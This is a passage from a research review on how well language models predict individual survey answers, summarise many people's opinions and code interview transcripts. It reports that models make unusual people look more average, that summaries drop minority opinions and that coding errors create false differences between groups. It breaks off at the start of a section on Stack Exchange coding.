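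The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because the averages came from other participants' answers to the same questions, and the models never received those answers. A model could therefore lose by mispredicting the average as well as the person. But this doesn't explain the low de-meaned R². When Ahn and colleagues measured the megastudy predictions relative to the model's own average for each question, the score rose only from 4.4 to 5.7 percent.

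The predictions contain a small amount of real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the megastudy predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.04 percent. The ANES result, the best of the four, came almost entirely from the questions about party and ideology. The squared correlations for those two questions were 19 and 21 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for patriotism.

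### How much of an answer belongs to the person

People don't always give the same answer twice, and no model can predict random changes. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions again about four weeks later, which allows these changes to be measured. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. A perfect predictor could therefore reach a de-meaned R² of about 61 percent, while the model reached 5.3 percent.

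The stable part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, which accounted for 6.4 percentage points. The remaining 54.8 points came from particular combinations of person and question. For example, Marta might enjoy both being alone and singing in a choir much more than most people do, and a general tendency to agree with things would not explain either preference.

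The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. Participants' earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the question-specific part, so it can be partly predicted. But there are no earlier answers to new questions, for which a digital twin would be most useful.

The model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of question-specific variance on ten questions about participants' own support for various policies, but only 0.4 of 49.7 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. Facts such as party and ideology help a good deal in predicting someone's view of a policy, but apparently very little in predicting how the same person responds to most other questions.

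### Richer records, newer models and fine-tuning

GPT-4.1's megastudy predictions improved when it was given more information about the participants. De-meaned R² was 0.1 percent with no information, 2.2 percent with demographic facts and 4.4 percent with the full record. Adding a summary of each person's psychological test results to the demographic facts raised it only to 2.5 percent.

Other models given the full record did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.2 and 3.4 percent. All of these models are from 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

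Fine-tuning produced more varied predictions that matched individuals less well, so the spread of predictions alone can't show whether a model captures people's individuality. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, this raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. For a fine-tuned Twin-2K-500 model, the recovered variance fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

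In SocSci210, one form of fine-tuning gave a de-meaned R² of 7.6 percent on the studies in the training data and 0.7 percent on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, scored 1.8 percent on the new studies. The fine-tuned model had learned how people answered particular questions, and this didn't carry over to other questions.

### Why unusual people get the largest errors

In the megastudy, the predicted deviations stayed small however far people's answers were from the average. As with the halfway estimates of sociability, the typical shortfall then grows in step with the deviation:

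average shortfall = (1 − fraction predicted) × actual deviation

Measured from the model's own averages, predictions had a correlation of about 0.24 with people's answers and typically had 63 percent of the human spread. Multiplying these published figures gives a rough estimate of 0.15 for the fraction. On average, the model's predictions would then be 8.5 points too low for people 10 points above average and 34 points too low for people 40 points above average.

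Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because answers contain noise, so a fair measurement has to correct for it. If answers in the megastudy were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, an ideal predictor's average prediction for the people at +40 would be about +24, compared with about +6 for the model.

It may seem that the model just needs to make bolder predictions, but the same figures suggest otherwise. With a correlation of 0.24, squared error is smallest when the predictions have 24 percent of the human spread. At 63 percent, and even with every average right, the squared error relative to giving everyone the average would be:

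1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.24 × 0.63 = 1.09

This is 9 percent worse than ignoring the person. The model's predictions vary less than the answers of a real population, but more than the model's information about each person justifies. On average, the predictions make people like Marta look more ordinary than they are, but on any one question the model might also wrongly predict an unusual answer for her.

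The model pulls its predictions towards a point that isn't exactly the human average. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's average prediction differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation. They also compared its predictions for each person with the default answers it gave without information about anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from a person's full record were 0.175 away from those default answers, 0.252 away from the person's own answers, and 0.132 away from predictions based on demographic facts alone.

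### Missing or unused information

A model could fail to recognise Marta because her record contains too little information relevant to the question, or because the model doesn't use the information that is there. Ahn and colleagues looked for unused information with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many facts. They trained a separate regression for each question on the records behind the personas and tested it on people whose answers were not used in training. Ridge regression reached a de-meaned R² of 9.0 percent in the megastudy and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the language models.

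The records therefore contained more information than the language models extracted. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question. If people with high extraversion scores disliked a certain advertisement, the regression could detect that pattern in the data, whereas the language model had to infer it from general knowledge. Some of the gap reflects this difference rather than a failure to use the record.

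Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Even when trained on 650 participants' answers to a question, XGBoost predicted other people's answers with a correlation below 0.29. GPT-4.1, which was given no answers to the question, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. This makes GPT-4.1 useful to a researcher who wants to know roughly who will respond more favourably to something new.

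Both comparisons suggest that missing information is the larger problem. Ridge regression explained only 9 and 15 percent of the variance, even when trained on other people's answers, far below the 61 percent that was stable in Twin-2K-500. A better method might predict more from the same records, so these figures are a lower bound on the information they contain. But the figures agree with the interview study by Su and colleagues, whose auditor traced most wrong predictions to things the interview had not covered.

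These results mostly resemble the guess about Marta made from a diary that stops in October. They are weaker evidence that models override clear facts about a person, because a questionnaire about personality and economic preferences seldom contains clear facts about how that person would answer the next question.

### Whose answers models predict best

Peng and colleagues also found that predictions tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Predictions were also more accurate for people with moderate political views and for those who attended religious services moderately often.

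A pull towards the average would produce the finding about moderates even if the model had just as much information about people at the extremes and no bias against their views. The differences by education and income could have another source. Peng and colleagues suggest that the text models are trained on represents some groups better than others. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the pattern needs confirmation in new data.

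In *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), people with the most experience of AI were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram collected 9,400 answers from 1,000 people who had taken part in five earlier studies of privacy, to questions such as how often they give a chatbot their name or phone number. Nine models predicted the answers from some combination of each person's demographics, previous experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 40.4 percent. On most questions, a prediction counted only if it exactly matched the person's choice from four or five options, so this score isn't comparable with the accuracy figures in the megastudy.

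Many people who worry about privacy share personal information anyway, so stated attitudes were often not the best guide to what people did. A model that relies on such a person's stated attitudes will make a coherent but wrong prediction. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. The study grouped people by their experience and concerns, not by how far their answers were from average, so experienced users may have been hard to predict for reasons other than being unusual.

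### When detail makes people more alike or more stereotyped

Adding detail to a persona can also make it less distinctive. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, measured how far apart different personas were in models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model converts its input into. In one large model, the average distance fell from 14.4 when personas gave only age and gender to 5.9 when they contained the most detail. The distance shrank in every model they tested, by 23 to 59 percent, and it shrank more in models trained to follow instructions.

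Distance inside a model is indirect evidence, since long descriptions with a similar layout may be close together even if the model can still distinguish the people described. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared predictions of whether people would click on marketing emails. The predictions were 70 percent accurate with personas that gave only age and gender, but 51 to 59 percent accurate with detailed profiles of ideal customers. Those profiles described types of customer, and much of their detail may have been irrelevant to email. In the megastudy, where the details came from the actual person, adding more of them improved the predictions slightly, so irrelevant detail seems more harmful than detail in general.

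In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested what models add to a description of an extreme personality. They gave five models 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in, and asked them to describe a matching person, including age, gender, sexual orientation and political outlook. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism. This scale covers traits such as hostility, impulsiveness and disregard for convention, and doesn't diagnose psychosis.

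With the original answers, GPT-4o made 29 percent of the people non-binary and 30 percent LGBTQ+. With maximum psychoticism, those shares rose to 89 and 94 percent, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35 to 98 percent. Maximum neuroticism had a smaller effect, with 40 percent non-binary and 40 percent LGBTQ+. GPT-3.5 hardly changed the genders or sexual orientations, so the association isn't common to all models.

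This differs from a pull towards the average because GPT-4o turned an extreme score into a stereotype of a minority. Amidei and colleagues warn that it could treat minority identities as signs of a disordered personality. However, the questionnaires didn't come from real people, and the models had to invent the identities, whereas a care worker's record would normally state a person's gender. The study shows what a model may fill in when a record omits a detail, but not that it would contradict what the record contains.

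### Choices more rational than people's

Some errors move predictions about ordinary people away from the average. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. Suppose someone can choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value, or average payout, is $50, so a person who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $40.

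When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions matched people's choices moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and matched neither people's choices nor the option of higher expected value well. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

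People make the same mistake about one another. In a second experiment, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. A human rater might therefore find a model's overly rational account of someone convincing.

In this case the norm is an ideal that most people don't meet. A model with this bias would be unusually good at predicting the atypical person who calculates every expected value, and worse at predicting the many people who prefer a sure thing. The megastudy found similar tendencies. Digital twins often answered factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. They were also more likely than their human counterparts to consider people fair and trustworthy, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Their answers matched people's less closely when one answer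 was more socially desirable than another. These results suggest that the pull towards an ideal that Sivaprasad and colleagues described also affects predictions about specific people.

### Why an interview study reached a better result

The most favourable evidence comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. Models then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The original version of the study reported that the models reproduced people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

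A revised version from November 2026 uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and replaces that headline with a fuller comparison. Here accuracy means choosing exactly the same answer as the person:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
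| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The table shows why a percentage of self-consistency can mislead. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3, which is 75 percent of people's self-consistency score of 79.5. The problem is more serious in Twin-2K-500, where Ahn and colleagues calculated that the average answer reaches 92.6 percent of people's self-consistency and the model only 89 percent. A model can therefore score close to 90 percent on this measure without distinguishing between people.

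The correlations in the two studies conflict for a similar reason. Peng and colleagues note that the original interview study calculated each correlation across the questions that one person answered. Nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others, so a model that predicts the average answer to each question will get a high correlation for every participant. The megastudy calculated each correlation across the people who answered one question, where predicting the average doesn't help.

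But the scoring method doesn't explain the whole difference. With interviews and survey answers combined, the model scored 13.5 points higher than always guessing the most common answer, which is two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. It distinguished between people far better than the models in the megastudy did, and Park and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

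The subject of the questions is a likely reason for the better survey results. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and a person's life story is relevant to all of these. Twin-2K-500 showed the same contrast between policy questions and the rest. In Park and colleagues' economic games with real money, predictions from the combined record had an average error of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 from demographics alone. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The predictions also remained more rational than people's behaviour. The newer model may also have contributed to the better survey results, but no study has tested old and new models on the same records and questions from both projects.

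Fine-tuning also worked better here. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open-weight model on other participants' full records and answers to the same questions, and it reached 75.2 percent. With demographics in place of the full records, the same training reached only 62.2 percent. Training on the full records apparently taught the model how a rich record relates to a particular question, which training on different questions had not done in the megastudy.

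Item-mean surrogacy in language models therefore depends on whether the record is relevant to the question and whether the model can connect the two. Even in this favourable case, the predictions made people look more alike than they were. Using the combined records closed 57 percent of the gap in spread between predictions from demographics and people's answers.

### What a predicted answer leaves out

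All these scores measure how well models tell people apart, not how models judge them. A model can make Marta look too ordinary without criticizing her, and it could predict all her answers correctly and still describe her solitude as a problem.

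## Summarising many people at once

A digital twin answers for one person at a time, but organisations often want one short text about many people, such as a summary of what residents told the council. The model is given everyone's opinions for this task, so it doesn't have to guess them. But it has to omit most of the material, and an opinion that only one person holds is easy to omit.

### DeliberationBank

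The most detailed evidence on whether summaries keep unusual opinions comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). To build a dataset called DeliberationBank, the researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States for their opinions on ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

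Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and 4,500 other people judged them. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

People can't check every summary against every opinion, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model on 80 percent of these judgements. This automatic judge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and scores the summary from 0 to 1 on each of the four qualities. The representativeness score estimates how well the summary reflects that person's opinion.

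The researchers used the judge to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over the four qualities, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.62. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers prompted the models for an overall summary of the comments and didn't mention minority opinions.

### Two definitions of a minority opinion

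To study minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country, and the other asked how AI had changed the person's life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's in the United States. The study counted only those who answered yes as the minority and grouped those who weren't sure with those who answered no.

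This definition depends on people knowing what others think, whereas the other uses only the text of the answers. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A method called Local Outlier Factor then measures how isolated each answer is. It finds the answer's nearest neighbours and calculates a density, which is higher when the neighbours are closer. It does the same for each neighbour, then divides the neighbours' average density by the answer's own density.

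A result near 1 means that the answer is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If an answer typically lies 0.5 from its neighbours, while they lie 0.1 from theirs, the result is about 5 and the answer is an outlier. The method compares local densities because people discuss some subjects in nearly identical words and others in many different ways. A single cut-off distance would flag too many answers on subjects where wording varies widely.

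The two minorities overlapped by less than 10 percent. Two invented answers show how that can happen. A man writes that tariffs will bring factories back, and believes that most Americans disagree with him. If 200 other participants wrote much the same, his answer has many close neighbours and isn't an outlier. A woman writes that AI helps her read her grandmother's handwritten recipes, and considers herself an ordinary user. If nobody else mentions anything similar, her answer is an outlier, so she fits the definition of an atypical person better than he does.

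Local Outlier Factor can also miss a small group whose members agree. Twenty people who express the same rare opinion in similar words may be one another's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated.

### How large the gap is

For each definition, the researchers subtracted the minority's average representativeness score from everyone else's. As a control, they also split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes. The judge's scale makes the gaps look smaller than they are, because ratings of 1 and 5 correspond to scores of 0.25 and 0.75. One step on the five-point scale is therefore 0.125, which gives the last column:

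| Comparison | Gap on the 0 to 1 scale | Gap in rating steps |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-identified minority, AI | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Outliers, the same two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
| Outliers, all ten original questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random splits | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 |

These gaps are small but much larger than chance would produce. The largest is about the same size as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap was largest for tariffs because fewer people considered themselves a minority on that question, which made their opinions easier to overlook. With only two questions, they couldn't test that explanation.

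An average gap can mean that a summary reflects every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that it omits a few completely, which is a large error for the people who hold them. If omitted opinions were rated 1 and fully covered ones 5, the models would produce a gap of 0.036 by omitting unusual opinions about 7 percentage points more often than others.

### Other explanations for the gap

The judge is only moderately accurate. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges. For representativeness, the correlation between the rankings was 0.47 on the original ten questions but only 0.20 on two new ones. Random errors in the scores largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of opinions, so they can't easily explain a consistent gap between groups.

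A systematic error in the judge could explain it. The people whose ratings trained the judge had not contributed to the summaries they rated. A rater with a rare opinion would often have found it missing from a summary because none of the contributors shared it. The judge may have learned from such cases to give rare opinions low scores, even when a summary covers them. Random splits can't reveal this error because they put the same mix of rare and common opinions in both groups.

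The results for individual models leave this possibility open. Across the ten questions, the gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from very small ones to GPT-5. Such similar gaps could come from the judge or from the task itself. But the self-identified minority, who were mostly different people, also scored lower, and an error that affects only unusually worded answers wouldn't explain both results. Comparing how people with rare and common opinions rate summaries that include their own contributions would settle the question.

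A summariser can leave out rare opinions even if it doesn't favour common ones. Suppose it includes each contribution with a probability of 10 percent, whatever the content. An opinion that one person expresses has a 10 percent chance of appearing in the summary, while one that 20 people express has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The summary therefore tends to make the group look more uniform than it is.

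Some older programs also under-represented small groups. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) tested eight programs that summarise by copying selected tweets. In a collection about the 2016 US election, 7 percent of tweets were neutral or attacked both candidates, so a proportional selection of 50 tweets would have contained three or four of them. Two programs selected only one, and another selected none. DeliberationBank contains no summaries by people, so it can't show whether a human summariser would do better than the models.

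### What counts as a fair summary

A short summary can't repeat everything, so whether an omission is unfair depends on what the summary is for. One standard is that each opinion gets space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, and another is that every distinct opinion gets at least some space.

Suppose a council asks 100 residents whether to scrap the night bus, and wants a summary of ten sentences:

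| Opinion | Residents | Sentences in proportion to numbers | Sentences with a place for every opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap it and save the money | 70 | 7 | 6 |
| Keep it for evenings out | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Run it only at weekends | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it, because a nurse without a car needs it for her night shifts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the proportional standard, the summary should leave the nurse out, because giving her a whole sentence would exaggerate her share of opinion tenfold. By the other standard, leaving her out is a failure, because she raised a consequence of the decision that nobody else mentioned. A proportional summary shows the council how popular the cut is, but the council needs to hear from the nurse if it wants to know whom the cut would hurt.

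Researchers have used versions of both standards. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) uses the proportional one. If 70 percent of the tweets lean left and 30 percent lean right, a summary that gives each side equal space counts as unfair. Dash and colleagues define both proportional and equal representation but don't call either better, because different uses may need different kinds of fairness. They apply their definitions to social groups, such as men and women, rather than to distinct opinions.

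Zhu and colleagues treat any difference in coverage between minority and majority opinions as bias, which is closer to the standard that every opinion should have a place. If opinions should instead get space in proportion to how many people hold them, rare ones would get less coverage, and a small gap would not in itself be a fault.

Careful wording can partly reconcile the standards. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) points out that proportional measures ignore both repetition in the input and words such as "most" and "a few". A summary can say in one sentence that most residents would scrap the bus, and in another that one resident, a nurse, couldn't get to work without it. This includes the nurse's view without misleading the reader about the numbers. It becomes harder with more distinct opinions. If 30 of the 100 residents each raised a different problem,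 a ten-sentence summary couldn't give each problem its own sentence, so the summariser would have to group them or leave some out.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which studies statements written on behalf of political parties, warns that merging minority concerns into one collective position can raise coverage while hiding disagreement. For example, the council's summary might be that residents want savings that protect essential travel. The nurse could recognise her concern in that sentence, but a councillor wouldn't learn from it that 70 people want to scrap the bus the nurse depends on.

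### Who drops out of parliamentary summaries

Readers of a parliamentary debate summary need to know who held each opinion as well as what the opinions were. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. After each model summarised a debate, a different model used only the summary to reconstruct each speaker's contribution. The researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech, on a scale where a speaker missing from the summary scores about 0. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

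Summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order.

Summarising in stages worked better. In the most elaborate version, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined all the issues, all the positions and so on, and wrote the final summary from those. The published regression results give these estimates of how closely a reconstruction would match the original speech:

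| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3, in one step | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3, in stages | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the staged method represented middle and late speakers better but early speakers somewhat worse. With Gemma 3, it represented all speakers almost equally but poorly, so it would score well on a measure based only on differences between speakers.

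Working in stages didn't remove two other gaps. Summaries by the Claude models represented English speakers better than speakers of other languages. The same gap appeared when models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so some of it may come from those translations or from comparing texts across languages. Most models also included more of what left-of-centre parties contributed. With Phi-4, this party gap became measurable only after the staged method had reduced the order effect. The party gap came mainly from omissions rather than false statements about what someone had argued.

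Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure how unusual each speech was, so their results don't show that models omit unusual opinions more often. But an omission loses more information when nobody else has made the same point. If a model skips one of ten speakers who want lower fishing quotas, the summary will still include that demand, whereas skipping the only speaker who mentions a particular harbour leaves the harbour out entirely.

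Another possible remedy is to count opinions before writing the summary. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can help larger models cover minority opinions, but it helps smaller models less consistently because they may struggle with the counting.

Models may not always favour the middle ground when they summarise political news. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on sets of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The models gave too little space to centrist perspectives and too much to partisan ones. The researchers measured this with a program that classifies text by political leaning, and its errors may have affected the result. A summary that loses rare opinions doesn't necessarily move towards moderate ones. If moderates are few or express themselves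 blandly, it can make a group look more divided than it is.

### Dialect and the order of contributions

In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) tested the effect of input order using tweets in three varieties of English, which they call African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Each of 25 topics had 90 tweets, 30 in each variety. Seven models summarised the tweets both in shuffled order and grouped by variety. The researchers measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, then subtracted the lowest similarity from the highest.

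With shuffled tweets, the average gap was 0.04. Grouping the tweets raised it to 0.14 with the White-aligned group first, 0.11 with the Hispanic-aligned group first and 0.09 with the African-American English group first. On average, the summary was closest to whichever group came first. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. People who wrote summaries did not noticeably favour tweets from any part of the list.

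The order effect varied greatly between models. BART, an older model, had gaps of 0.15 to 0.23 with grouped tweets and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Claude 3 Opus had gaps of 0.05 or 0.06 in every order, but its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American English ones. Shuffling can't correct this gap, because it barely changes with order. Part of the gap may come from wording, because a summary in standard English will resemble tweets in standard English even if it covers everyone's points.

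Newer models can also be sensitive to order. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise sets of three articles about abortion in every possible order. The summaries scored as closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the variation in that score, and had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. Portland State University, where Olabisi and Agrawal did their research, describes a later study in which six models used about twice as much from the first quarter of a text as from the last. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found no significant order effect in their news summaries.

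DeliberationBank's appendix reports a test that found no consistent effect from the order of answers, although the paper's introduction lists sensitivity to order among its findings. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 either the first 500 or all 1,000 answers to each of the two questions. The judge's scores for representativeness didn't rise or fall steadily with an answer's place in the list.

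This result is compatible with the dialect study. The DeliberationBank test did not group answers by type, and Olabisi and Agrawal also found little imbalance when they shuffled the tweets. The measures also differ. DeliberationBank's judge scores whether a summary reflects a person's opinion, regardless of whose answer the model drew on. If the 900th person repeats a point the 10th person made, both can score well even if the model used nothing from the end of the list. In the parliamentary study, a speaker scored well only if the summary attributed the point to that speaker.

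An opinion that only one person holds doesn't get this protection from repetition. The DeliberationBank test averaged common and rare opinions at each position in the list, so it could have missed an order effect that applied only to rare ones. It also doesn't cover batch submissions, which are common in public consultations, where a union or residents' association sends in its members' comments together. If the night-shift workers' objections are all at the end of a long file, the dialect study is the better guide to what might happen to those objections.

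## Language models as coders of interviews

Unlike a model that summarizes interviews, a model that codes them labels every passage, so it doesn't have to leave anyone out, but it can still choose the wrong label. Researchers now commonly use models this way. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, for example, used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to code unstructured data. Researchers test such models by comparing their labels with those that human coders gave the same passages.

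### How labelling errors create a false difference

Suppose a council interviews 1,000 people who live alone and 1,000 who live with others, and a model marks those who describe being lonely. In each group, 100 people really are lonely. The model misses 20 percent of the lonely people and wrongly marks 5 percent of the rest, so it marks 125 people in each group. Both counts are too high, but the council still learns that loneliness is equally common in both groups.

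Now suppose the model often mistakes contented solitude for loneliness. It wrongly marks 15 percent of the people who live alone and aren't lonely:

| | Truly lonely | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live with others | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Live alone, same error rates | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Live alone, more false alarms | 100 | 80 | 135 | 215 |

The council would report that 21.5 percent of people who live alone are lonely, compared with 12.5 percent of everyone else. The model labelled 89 percent of the 2,000 people correctly, but its errors created this difference between two groups that are equally likely to be lonely. Adding more interviews would not remove the difference, and would make the council more confident that it is real.

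Errors that occur at the same rate in every group do less damage, but they can still shrink a real difference between groups. If 200 of the people living alone were lonely, a model with the original error rates would mark 200 people in that group as lonely, against 125 in the other group. A real difference of 10 percentage points would shrink to 7.5. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that both kinds of error can mislead later analysis even when accuracy and agreement are high. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that models also differ in the errors they make, so a finding can depend on which model the researcher chose.

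### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) looked for errors of this kind in 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. The interviewees, Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours, talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists developed a list of codes from some of the transcripts and labelled 789 interviews. Some codes separate ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, such as living with dignity. Others record whether parents have the money or knowledge to help, and whether they rely on God.

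The study tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and the chat version of that Llama model on 19 codes. Each prompt defined one code, gave four worked examples and asked for an interpretation before the label. For comparison, Ashwin and colleagues used iQual, which trains a separate small model for each code on the sociologists' labels.

Most of the codes were rare, so the main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of relevant passages it found. A perfect coder scores 1. Averaged over the codes, iQual scored 0.54, ChatGPT 0.41 and the Llama models 0.29 and 0.27. ChatGPT's accuracy was 91 percent, but only because accuracy also counts passages that were correctly left without a code, and any given code doesn't apply to most passages.

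All three language models applied most codes too often, by differing amounts. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about 3 times as often. Anyone relying on ChatGPT would have concluded that these parents' hopes were far more secular than they were. Ashwin and colleagues compare this over-prediction to preconceptions that a model brings from its training data. If that explanation is right, the models made the parents look more like the people who wrote the training text, but the study didn't test it.

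To see whether errors depended on the speaker, the researchers used a regression:

model's label − sociologists' label = a + b₁ × refugee + b₂ × education + … + noise

The other characteristics included the parent's age and sex, the child's sex, income and experience of trauma. If errors were unrelated to who was speaking, every b would be zero. iQual showed evidence of bias on one of 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5 percent threshold. The language models showed strong evidence of bias on many codes.

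Some of those failures may be less serious than they look, because a model can fail this test while making errors at the same rate for everyone. In the last version of the loneliness example, the model marks 25 too many people in one group and none too many in the other, only because the true numbers differ. If the labels are better than chance, equal error rates can shrink a real difference between groups but can't enlarge, reverse or create one.

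ChatGPT's labels not only shrank differences but also changed some conclusions. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their neighbours did. ChatGPT's labels showed no significant difference, and the estimate had the opposite sign. In ChatGPT's labels, parents whose eldest child was a boy also appeared significantly more likely to have low ambitions for the child's education. The sociologists' labels did not support this, and iQual's labels for the larger sample weakly suggested the opposite.

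Translation may have contributed. The models worked from machine translations into English, and the Rohingya interviews had first been translated into Bengali. iQual could learn from the sociologists' labels how a given idea was usually translated, whereas the language models had only the definitions and four examples.

These models are now old. Ashwin and colleagues' journal version, published online in May 2025, added Llama 3 and reached the same conclusion. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) offers related evidence from a much newer model, GPT-5.4, which rated the quality of interview answers. Its ratings agreed strongly with people's overall. The researchers then examined 40 cases of especially large disagreement. In 19, the speaker had used language specific to a culture or setting without explaining it, as when marines referred to "EPWs". Another 10 were short replies like "mm-hmm",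 which the model rated lower than people did on most measures. Cases picked for their disagreement can't show how common the problem is, but these suggest that a terse speaker, or one who talks as an insider, is still at a disadvantage.

### Rare labels in online discussions

A model can also distort the results by consistently misapplying particular labels, whoever is speaking. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 116 quotations from software professionals on Stack Exchange. Researchers had already sorted the quotations into seven kinds of behaviour connected with psychological safety, people's sense that they can speak up at work without being punished. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash each sorted the same quotations ten times. Average kappa was between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included examples.

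Without examples, the models disagreed with the human coders in much the same way:

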